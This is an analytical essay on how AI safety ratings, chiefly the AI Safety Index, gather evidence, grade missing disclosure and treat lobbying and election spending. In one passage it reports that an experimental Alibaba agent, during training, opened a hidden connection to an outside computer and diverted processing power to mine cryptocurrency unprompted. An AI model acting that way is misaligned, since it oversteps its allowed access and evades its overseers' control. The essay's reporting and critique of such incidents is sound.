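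Published documents therefore make up most of the evidence. Axios similarly reports that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. Even the Risk Assessment domain, which is supposed to cover tests that companies have carried out rather than promises to test, relies on the companies' own accounts, and the reviewers saw none of the tests themselves. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of the system card, a document that a company publishes with a new model. The summary described how nine experts in biology and two in chemistry had probed the model for help with weapons. For DeepSeek's V4 and Mistral's Large 3, the corresponding entries were "Not Mentioned".

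In the institute's survey, companies describe themselves and outside experts grade the descriptions, whereas in the surveys behind the CPI, executives give their opinion of a country. The institute emailed the companies 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies, and five of the nine companies replied. Google DeepMind, for example, used its reply to share its internal whistleblowing policy.

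The AI Safety Index does not poll the companies' staff. Its closest indicator, on whether employees feel able to report dangers, relies on leaders' behaviour, outside reports and past incidents. An anonymous poll would measure this more directly. The index arguably takes too little account of insiders' views, whereas the CPI's critics complain that its sources give them too much weight.

None of the 37 indicators depends on whether a company has broken the law. The one on major safety incidents comes closest, but only Meta's entry includes a court verdict against the company. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The verdict is not clearly about AI, since Meta had tried to keep any mention of its chatbots out of the trial. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind include lawsuits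 over suicides, some of which were settled. Mistral's entry describes hackers stealing its source code.

Alibaba's entry shows that the indicator covers more than lawbreaking. During training, an experimental AI agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to. The company's firewall caught the agent, and Alibaba's researchers described the episode in a paper. A safety rating should record such an event, though an index of legal violations would probably have left it out.

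The four benchmarks depend less on what companies choose to publish than the Index's other evidence does. AIR-Bench measures the share of 5,694 harmful requests that a model appropriately refuses. Z.ai scored 0.94, slightly above OpenAI's 0.93 and well above Anthropic's 0.86. Alibaba came first on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, with 0.98. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba finished fifth and sixth in the Index overall. Each got its best grade, a C-, in Current Harms, the only domain that includes benchmarks.

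Refusing harmful requests is only one part of safety, so the tests of refusal don't show that the documents flatter the American leaders. The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks include tests of whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can hijack it. Lower scores are better on these benchmarks, and Anthropic had the best average at 34.8, compared with 54.5 for Z.ai and 56.3 for Alibaba. Benchmark results also have gaps. Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of the four benchmarks, and Google DeepMind's average of 0.87 on HELM Safety appears to leave out a score of zero on the test for social discrimination. Including the zero would lower the average to about 0.70.

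### Why legality matters less than in the CPI

When a CPI source asks about "corruption", people mostly take the word to mean illegal abuse, so the law largely determines what they count. Raters of AI developers could not rely on the law in this way, because too few laws cover those developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models. The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of these laws as background and tells them that the summary does not set the thresholds for grades.

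Most of what reviewers criticise is lawful, or at least nobody has shown otherwise. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group. xAI pays outsiders who find ordinary security flaws, but not those who find problems with its models' behaviour. In August 2025 Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, having previously asked for permission in most cases. Reviewers used all of this as evidence for their grades without having to show that any of it was illegal.

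The watermarking indicator gives credit for both legally required and voluntary measures. China requires companies to label AI-generated content, so DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba get credit for complying. Google DeepMind gets credit for SynthID, a watermarking system it chose to develop. In the winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute observed that domestic rules gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability on some indicators. The law can therefore raise a company's grade, but it does not determine which conduct reviewers consider.

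SB 53 also gives companies some control over what is illegal. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Regulators have much less to enforce if a company promises only to act "as appropriate" than if it promises something precise. This is a modest version of Kaufmann's point that powerful interests help to decide which of their practices are legal. Unlike the law, SaferAI's rating penalizes a company for being vague.

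### What the scope still leaves out

A rating can cover legal but harmful conduct in principle and still omit most of it in practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this gap in its Current Harms domain, which focuses on benchmarks and how well safeguards resist attack. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute lists harms that standardised tests do not capture: psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, wrongful deaths, the erosion of users' independent thinking, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental costs. It concludes that the domain "likely understates the true scope of harm" and plans to broaden it.

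The new indicator for major incidents already covers some of the deaths and self-harm. No indicator covers environmental harm. In the Existential Safety domain, reviewers consider whether a company has a plan to prevent extreme concentration of power once AI can replace human workers. A company can therefore lose marks for lacking such a plan, but no indicator measures how much power it has already gathered.

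The institute's explanation is that many of these harms are difficult to quantify, attribute or compare. That is convincing for some of them. If pupils are learning less because they use chatbots, nobody knows how to divide the blame among nine companies. It is less convincing for environmental harms, since a company could report how much electricity and water its data centres use. The more likely obstacle there is that companies don't disclose these figures, not that they are hard to measure.

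These omissions might favour the companies at the top, but the evidence does not establish this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in second and third place, make some of the most widely used chatbots, so a fuller count of self-harm and wrongful deaths would probably lower their scores more than Mistral's. Yet a company with more users will have more incidents even if its product is no more dangerous. Whether the omissions unfairly favour these companies depends on whether the rating should measure total harm or harm per user, and the institute does not say which it intends. Total harm matters more to the public, but harm per user better indicates how careful a company has been.

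The institute selects the nine developers it grades mainly for the capability of their models and their continued investment, and includes at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It leaves out Microsoft, which scored 3 percent on AI Lab Watch, and Palantir, the defence software company whose platform brought Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. The Index covers Anthropic's part in that arrangement but does not grade Palantir. The CPI similarly leaves out the lawyers and accountants who help corrupt officials move their money.

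### The case for a narrow rating

The natural reply is that a safety rating need not measure corporate virtue. A hygiene inspector does not mark a restaurant down for underpaying its waiters, and diners would find the hygiene score less useful if she did. Likewise, a hospital choosing an AI model wants to know whether the developer tests for dangerous behaviour and responds when something goes wrong. If the grade also reflected electricity use, a careless company with clean power could score higher than a careful one with dirty power, and the hospital could not tell from the grade which company was more careful.

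A narrow rating is also easier to interpret and defend. People who disagree about election money or military contracts can still agree that a company should test its models before releasing them. Each disputed subject a rater adds makes the grade depend more on the rater's politics, which is again the problem of "concept stretching".

This defence works well for SaferAI, which says it rates frameworks and does. It is harder to apply to the AI Safety Index, whose makers promise to assess how "responsibly" companies behave and have already included military work and engagement with regulation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the Index as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves rather than as a ranking of products. A company's political conduct is harder to dismiss as irrelevant to a rating of its governance than to a rating of its products.

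A rater who cares only about safety still has a reason to include lobbying against a law on independent audits, because it can make AI less safe even if the company's own testing stays the same. Similarly, a restaurant hygiene inspector may ignore the waiters' wages, but she should care if the owner persuades the council to abolish inspections. The same rater can consistently leave out water use. Concentration of power falls somewhere between the two, because it becomes a safety matter if a company grows too powerful for governments to regulate.

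Military work is harder to classify, because people disagree about whether it is the developer's conduct or the military's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business" and that a defence ministry has more legitimacy to make them, according to the evidence the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers. On this view, a rating of Mistral should cover only the quality of what it supplies. The reviewers who criticised Anthropic over the Minab strike took a different view, because they faulted the developer even though any decision to use Claude there would have been the Pentagon's.

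## What companies disclose, and how missing evidence is graded

Anyone who holds Anthropic responsible for the Minab strike still has to find out what part, if any, Claude played in it. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that the military used Claude there. Raters cannot make it answer, nor can they make AI companies disclose most of what happens inside them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot independently verify their claims and that it must assume official reports are truthful. Even a truthful report can mislead if the company leaves out its worst results.

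### How a fact reaches a rater

Most facts in safety ratings come from the companies' own documents. A safety team runs a test, and someone decides whether the result goes into the system card. The company can lawfully leave out the test, its conditions or its result.

Companies' disclosures may also be incomplete. Since August 2024 Anthropic has published the system prompts (standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour) for its Claude apps. The institute praises this as part of Anthropic's "industry-leading transparency" but notes that the published prompts omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. xAI promised regular updates to its published prompts after two incidents in 2025, one of which led its Grok model to make racially charged statements. When the institute collected its evidence in 2026, xAI had last updated the prompts in December 2025.

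System cards accompany new releases, so they may tell outsiders little about a model that only the company's staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore recommends regular reports on internal use, with the more sensitive details sent privately to regulators or outside evaluators. Companies can already do some of this voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it described an unreleased model in its August risk report (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Private reports would help regulators, but a rater who relies on public evidence would never see them.

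The institute uses its survey to fill some of these gaps. Z.ai, for example, has no public plan for monitoring the models it uses internally, but it told the institute that it logs all their inputs and outputs and keeps the records for at least 30 days. A company can skip questions, as Z.ai did with the whole section on whistleblowing, or ignore the survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied in 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had replied to every earlier edition.

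Journalists uncover some of what companies do not disclose. In July 2025 Business Insider obtained internal documents about "Project Skippy", in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to help Grok learn to recognise emotions. By late 2025 xAI had not responded publicly. But journalists probably investigate famous companies more, so a lack of bad press about a smaller developer may only mean that nobody has investigated it.

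Lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence, but the company can often settle before a trial makes that evidence public. Raters also have to remember that a lawsuit begins with an allegation. The institute's evidence includes the case of Victoria Woodall, a Google sales employee who alleged that the company had retaliated against her for whistleblowing. A London tribunal dismissed all three of her claims.

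Outside tests are harder for a company to shape. Anyone can run a safety benchmark on a publicly available model, but testing before release requires the developer's permission. OpenAI told the institute that government bodies in the US and Britain and several independent organisations had tested GPT-5.5. It reports their findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides what to report, though it says it also lets testers publish their own findings. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The institute adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers, which limits the testers' independence, and that other companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish.

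### Agreements that keep employees quiet

Employees often know what the published documents leave out, but their contracts may stop them from talking about it. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal certain information, and a non-disparagement agreement can forbid criticism even when the facts are already public.

OpenAI's agreements with departing employees became a scandal in 2024, when it emerged that those who refused to sign a non-disparagement clause could lose company shares they had already earned. Few people would give up that much money for the right to criticise a former employer. In June 2024, AI workers publicly called for a "right to warn" about dangers. In July, Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

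By its own account, OpenAI's current position is much less restrictive. It told the institute in 2026 that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but not reports within the company or to regulators. It also said it now has non-disparagement clauses only where they bind both the company and the employee.

The reviewers' strongest complaint in 2026 concerned Meta. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and later wrote a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court. An emergency ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her lawyer says he cannot promote the book either.

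Wynn-Williams worked on public policy rather than AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta who was considering speaking out would surely notice what happened to her. The US labour board has ruled some clauses in Meta's earlier agreements of this kind unlawful, but the arbitration shows that a company can still enforce one.

New laws in California (SB 53) and Illinois (SB 315) protect certain employees from retaliation, mainly when they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. The laws also require an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. An employee could use either route without the public learning of the danger.

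The institute checked whether each company's policy protects employees who responsibly approach the media after other channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent. Google scored 10 out of 10 on this item, OpenAI scored 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored 0. Anthropic came first in the Index overall, but by this measure its employees have less protection than Google's if they make a danger public.

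### Reports that came late, in part or not at all

Companies have become less open since 2024, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from a change in method, because the researchers revised the indicators and had to gather the evidence themselves for six companies that did not supply a report.

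But some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it remained one of the most open companies in the study.

Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. They published more about safety tests, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that has already seen the test questions can score well without being safe.

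Companies have also published model documentation late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives two examples from 2025. Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Even a complete report is less useful when it is late, because people are already using the model and the company has less reason to change it.

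OpenAI's case in 2026 is harder to classify. In May the company published a safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. The framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of human control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that this broke the law. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

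OpenAI did publish other evaluations of the models, based on an older internal framework, including one in which GPT-6 Astra reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks. But the older framework does not assess loss of control, so OpenAI did not publish the rating it had promised for that danger. The Midas Project argues that this was illegal, but if OpenAI is right, a company can lawfully promise a rating and then publish a different assessment. None of this affected the summer 2026 grades, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

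Most Chinese models lack published safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31, and that nine had results by launch. The 3.6% figure probably exaggerates the problem, since it includes models from as early as 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. The companies may also have tested privately.

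A safety section can add almost no information to a document. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the documentation of models that anyone can download and run. Many developers warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how they tested it or when it failed. A rater who checks only whether a safety section exists would give credit for this warning.

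### How raters grade silence

When a rater finds no information, the company may have nothing to report or may be hiding something. To grade the quality of whistleblowing policies, the Future of Life Institute checked each company against 29 items, such as protection from retaliation, and gave 0 wherever it had no information.

| Company | Main evidence on its policy | Average out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
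| Anthropic | Published policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Survey answers | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Published policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Published harassment policy and survey answers | 4.7 |
| xAI | Survey answers from winter 2025 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | Published code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Brief public statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | None found | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | None found; skipped these survey questions | 0.0 |

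Google DeepMind scored almost as high for its survey answers as Anthropic did for its published policy. xAI kept some points only because the institute reused xAI's answers from the previous edition. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel. If that is true, its score of 0.5 reflects what outsiders can check rather than how well it protects its staff.

The indicator on companies' whistleblowing records has the opposite problem, because a company that nobody knows anything about appears to have a clean record. The institute found no public reports of retaliation or of disputes over secrecy agreements at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that no incidents had been reported.

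The silent companies gained little from having no known scandals. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F for governance. Alibaba got a D-, even though it had dismissed an employee who publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Reviewers may have had several reasons, but they seem to have given more weight to a little published policy than to the absence of a known scandal.

Raters have a good argument for counting missing results against a company. A company that has tested its model and found it safe has good reason to publish the results, so a rater can reasonably suspect that a company that publishes none has run no tests or disliked what it found. The argument is weaker when publishing could do harm, for example by helping attackers. It also assumes that the company cares what the public thinks. Chinese developers must submit security assessments to regulators, and they may see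 little benefit in also reporting to a foreign nonprofit. The institute warns its reviewers that voluntary commitments may be scarce in China partly because regulators there have different expectations.

### An example with two firms

Suppose a rater wants to check 20 safety practices at each of two firms. Firm A has faults in 10 of them and firm B in 6, so B is safer. A discloses 80 percent of its practices and B 20 percent. Suppose also, for now, that the disclosed practices are a random sample. On average, the rater sees 8 of A's faults and 1.2 of B's.

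| What the rater does | Firm A | Firm B | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the faults it can see | 8 | 1.2 | B |
| Rewards openness | 80% disclosed | 20% disclosed | A |
| Gives credit only for good practices it can see | 8 | 2.8 | A |
| Divides visible faults by disclosed practices | 50% | 30% | B |

The rater who counts faults picks the right firm, but mostly by luck. If B had 39 faults and hid 80 percent of them, it would still look better than A, because the rater would see fewer than 8. The rater who rewards openness picks the wrong firm but encourages B to disclose more. Giving credit only for visible good practices has the same effect, and resembles the institute's rule for whistleblowing policies.

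Dividing visible faults by disclosed practices gives the correct fault rate for both firms, because what they disclose is a fair sample of what they do. This method fails if B can choose which four practices to publish, because it will choose four good ones and the rater will see no faults. The rater would need to know what B left out, which usually requires someone with access to B's internal records, such as an outside auditor.

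### Do open companies gain or lose?

Disclosure sometimes exposes a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It admitted that testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks before its staff use a model widely. Other developers may do the same or worse, but they disclosed too little for the reviewers to criticise them for it. Even so, OpenAI led the Risk Assessment domain, partly because it worked with a wide range of outside testers.

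More open companies generally do better. The five that answered the survey all ranked above the four that did not. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition in which it did not answer the survey.

These results do not prove that the survey caused the difference. Reviewers had other reasons to mark xAI down, including reports that people used Grok to generate sexual images of children on a mass scale. More careful companies may also be more willing to answer questions about safety. But Z.ai and Alibaba published little and still had good benchmark results, which suggests that they may be safer than their ratings indicate.

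If all ten indicators in Information Sharing had equal weight, answering the survey would add at most about 0.07 points to a company's overall score (4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6). That is more than the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which did not. The true effect could be smaller or larger, because the institute lets its reviewers choose their own weights.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still lead the table if reviewers graded missing evidence much more generously. Suppose the reviewers had given DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral a C for governance instead of an F, because nobody had shown any wrongdoing. Each company's overall score would have risen by about a third of a point at most. DeepSeek and Mistral could have overtaken xAI, but Z.ai would have remained behind Meta. The reviewers' approach to missing evidence does favour companies that publish more, which are mostly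 the best-ranked ones, but it doesn't explain why those three lead.

General openness counts for less in the AI Safety Index than openness about safety. Wan and colleagues placed Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in the same middle group for transparency, yet DeepSeek failed the safety index. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency, but the safety index does not cover it.

A company can release a model for anyone to download and still withhold the information that a safety rater needs. Among developers of such models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. This gap partly answers Mistral's complaint that the institute penalises open releases.

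Wealthy companies do not always score high on transparency. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little benefit in a high one. They also found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher. A transparency score can therefore partly reflect how much effort a company puts into the rating process.

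Rankings can also change quickly. Among the six companies scored in all three editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

Raters who measure documentation can still disagree about which developers are open. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) put xAI among the best developers, with about 80 percent of the documentation it looked for. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. The Atlas concentrates on what developers publish about their models and gives extra weight to safety, whereas Wan and colleagues also ask about data, labour and computing power. The Atlas still found its largest gaps in safety documentation, especially on tests of whether models deceive people.

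Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance have relied on disclosure for longer than raters of AI developers have. Investors use ESG ratings to find responsible companies, but researchers have found that a company can improve its rating while polluting more or treating its workers worse, because raters give it credit for promises it does not keep. When one rating agency gave certain criteria more weight, companies reported better results on those criteria within the same month, but the researchers found no evidence that the companies' conduct improved.

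AI developers could respond to safety ratings in the same way. The institute publishes all 29 items in its test of whistleblowing policies, so a company could add the missing sentences to its policy without changing how managers treat people who complain. Publishing the items is still useful, because companies learn what a good policy contains and employees can then hold managers to that policy.

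More disclosure does not always help raters agree, either. Research summarised by the PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment, covered companies in 69 countries from 2004 to 2016 and found that three major ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. One explanation is that extra information gives raters more ways to measure the same thing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (2022) describes the opposite result in the United States, where voluntary ESG reports were associated with less disagreement. The type of disclosure may matter, since a report that explains a company's figures could settle questions that more figures alone would not. Neither result shows whether the raters were right, because raters who agree may all have been misled by the same report.

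Unlike a reader of corporate reports, raters of AI developers can ask every company the same question and publish which ones didn't answer. This works only if the raters know what to ask. If a company gives money to a political group that doesn't have to name its donors, they may not know there is a donation to ask about.

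## Lobbying, election money and trade associations

American law requires companies to report what they spend on federal lobbying but lets them give to some political groups without public disclosure. Raters of AI developers therefore have good evidence about some kinds of political influence and very little about others. Lobbying and election money are the AI industry's closest match to what Ang calls access money, the payments or favours that buy elites valuable privileges. The AI Safety Index examines how companies try to influence AI laws, but looks mainly at the positions they take and only occasionally at the money behind them.

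### What the public can find out

Companies influence American politicians through lobbyists, trade associations, election money and the movement of people between business and government. Each channel has its own disclosure rules:

| Channel | What the public can usually find out | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists, on the staff or hired | Spending each quarter, topics and bills, lobbyists' names | Which side the company took, and which officials it met |
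| Trade associations | The association's own lobbying total and topics | Which members pushed for a position, and what each one paid |
| Election money | Super PACs' donors and spending | Who gives to political nonprofits, which can pass money to super PACs |
| Hiring from government | Registered lobbyists' earlier senior government jobs | The work of former officials who advise a company without registering as lobbyists |

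An accurate lobbying report can therefore still leave unclear what a company lobbied for. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, among other topics, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). They may have wanted tighter limits on the chips that Chinese rivals can buy, relief from the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's own models in June, or both.

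A trade association lets a company oppose a bill without doing so in its own name. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 315, the Illinois law that requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute cites this opposition in its evidence on both companies. This is reasonable because members fund the association's work, but an association can take a position that some of its members dislike.

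Election money is the easiest to hide. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Leading the Future, the group that Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped to found, is a network of super PACs and nonprofits. The super PACs must name their donors, but the nonprofits generally don't have to. If a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public may learn the nonprofit's name but not where its money came from.

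People move in both directions between companies and governments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in Mistral and one of its advisers. In the United States, the White House appointed the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia to a council that advises it on AI.

### Federal lobbying in 2026

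Five of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index are American. The table shows what they or their parent companies spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. The figure for xAI is what X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls, spent.

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
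| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| X | $0.19 million | $0.19 million |

The first column comes from Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions armies of lobbyists* and the second from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Both organisations campaign against the industry's political power, but the companies reported the sums. Axios gives lower amounts for Google, $2.9 million and $3.57 million, perhaps because its figures leave out other companies that Alphabet owns. Google would come second on the list with either set of figures.

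*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. The two groups must be counting differently, so POGO's total cannot simply be added to the table. Companies do not have to report fourth-quarter spending until January 2027.

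Anthropic and OpenAI began with little lobbying but are quickly catching up with older companies. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had spent more than in all of 2025. The older companies still have far more lobbyists, with Issue One counting 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta in the second quarter. Companies outside AI also run large lobbying operations. Michael Beckel, who works on money in politics at Issue One, told Fortune (2026) that companies in all sectors "want to have friends in Washington".

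These sums cover every subject a company lobbies on, so they are a poor measure of efforts to influence AI safety laws. In the first quarter Meta's lobbyists also worked on data privacy, encryption and children's safety online. Even Anthropic, which sells little besides AI, lobbied on defence procurement and "acceptable use policy", the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon. Some of that lobbying may have been meant to get the government to lift its blacklisting of the company, not to change safety rules.

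Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. This suggests that Meta and Google would still be ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI if the table covered only AI, but the gap could be much smaller.

### Election money

The sums in elections are larger. Technology companies had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterms by the time Tech Oversight reported the first-quarter lobbying figures. Leading the Future accounted for much of the money raised for AI policy. It had raised over $125 million since mid-2025 and spent almost $16 million by May 2026, according to the evidence the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers. The difference between the amounts raised and spent matters to a rater because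 unspent money may still influence a politician who fears that the group will spend it against her.

Meta set up its own groups, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. Issue One reports that Meta pledged them "tens of millions of dollars" to influence state elections. The Brennan Center also treats these groups as separate from Leading the Future. But Birhane and colleagues describe a single super PAC formed by Brockman, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Since specialists disagree about which company is behind which committee, a rater covering nine companies could easily make a mistake.

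On the other side, Anthropic gave Public First Action, a group that supports "guardrails" on AI, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The total is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

The two sides opposed each other in a congressional race in New York. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had written the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill that industry groups with ties to Google and Meta opposed. Leading the Future attacked him. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, part of what Earle describes as a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow Democrat.

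The result does not show that Leading the Future's money decided the race, because voters had other reasons to prefer Lasher and Bores also had millions of dollars behind him. The result may still deter legislators in other states from sponsoring similar bills, because they now know that doing so could bring a well-funded campaign against them. Such deterrence would weaken AI regulation without appearing in any vote count. The support Bores received could instead encourage sponsors by showing that they might have help against such a campaign.

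The race also raises the question of whose money counts as a company's money. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company does not directly fund any super PAC. Brockman funds Leading the Future as an individual. It would be odd for a rater to ignore his gifts, since he is one of OpenAI's leaders and the super PAC campaigns on the laws that govern its products. But a rater who counts leaders' personal gifts needs a rule for which ones to include. Reed Hastings, the Netflix founder who sits on Anthropic's board, and his wife gave more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years. That money probably had little to do with AI, so adding it to Anthropic's total would make the total less informative.

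### Evidence that the influence works

Spending shows that a company is trying to influence the government, but not that it succeeds. Issue One points to several favours that Meta received or sought in 2026. Zuckerberg was appointed to the White House council hours after juries in California and New Mexico ordered Meta to pay damages over harm to children. The White House later helped Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, avoid testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety. Meta also tried to amend a children's safety bill to protect the industry from lawsuits.

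These episodes look like access money, and Issue One presents them that way, but a government that wanted advice on AI might have invited Zuckerberg even if Meta had no lobbyists. The reporters in Dincer and Johnston's survey of American states faced the same difficulty in judging whether money had made a difference. Meta's attempt to get the clause into the bill is better evidence of its aims than of its money's influence.

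Birhane and colleagues offer a more systematic study of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers rules or regulators towards its own benefit at the public's expense. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories from earlier research and news reports, including work on tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical companies. The list includes lobbying, political contributions, the revolving door and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety while doing little about it. They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

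The number 249 is not an estimate of how much capture occurs, which the researchers say their study "does not seek to quantify". The sample could not have supported one. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection made by a group of researchers, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the second, and the revolving door in 24 percent and 5 percent. Reuters may seldom report lobbying because a routine meeting between a lobbyist and an official is not news, so counting articles could miss the most ordinary kind of influence.

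Identifying the mechanisms also takes a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed every disagreement until they agreed, or dropped the label if the evidence did not convince them both. This method is useful for building a list, but another pair of readers might have got quite different counts.

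Much of what Birhane and colleagues found is also alleged law-breaking. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was "elusion of law", which includes disregarding privacy, copyright or competition law and interpreting it in contentious ways. The list also includes bribery. These instances would have to be removed before using the study to measure how much *legal* influence a rating misses, so it is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a count.

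### What the AI Safety Index records

The Future of Life Institute has one indicator for companies' involvement in AI safety laws. Its evidence includes public statements, testimony, responses to consultations and membership of trade associations that lobby on safety. For the American companies, the entries mostly cover the positions in the table below. SB 1047 was a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53 is the narrower law that followed it. The last column covers "preemption", a federal law that would override the states' AI laws.

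| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Called for federal leadership |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Trade group opposed | Supported |
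| xAI | Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

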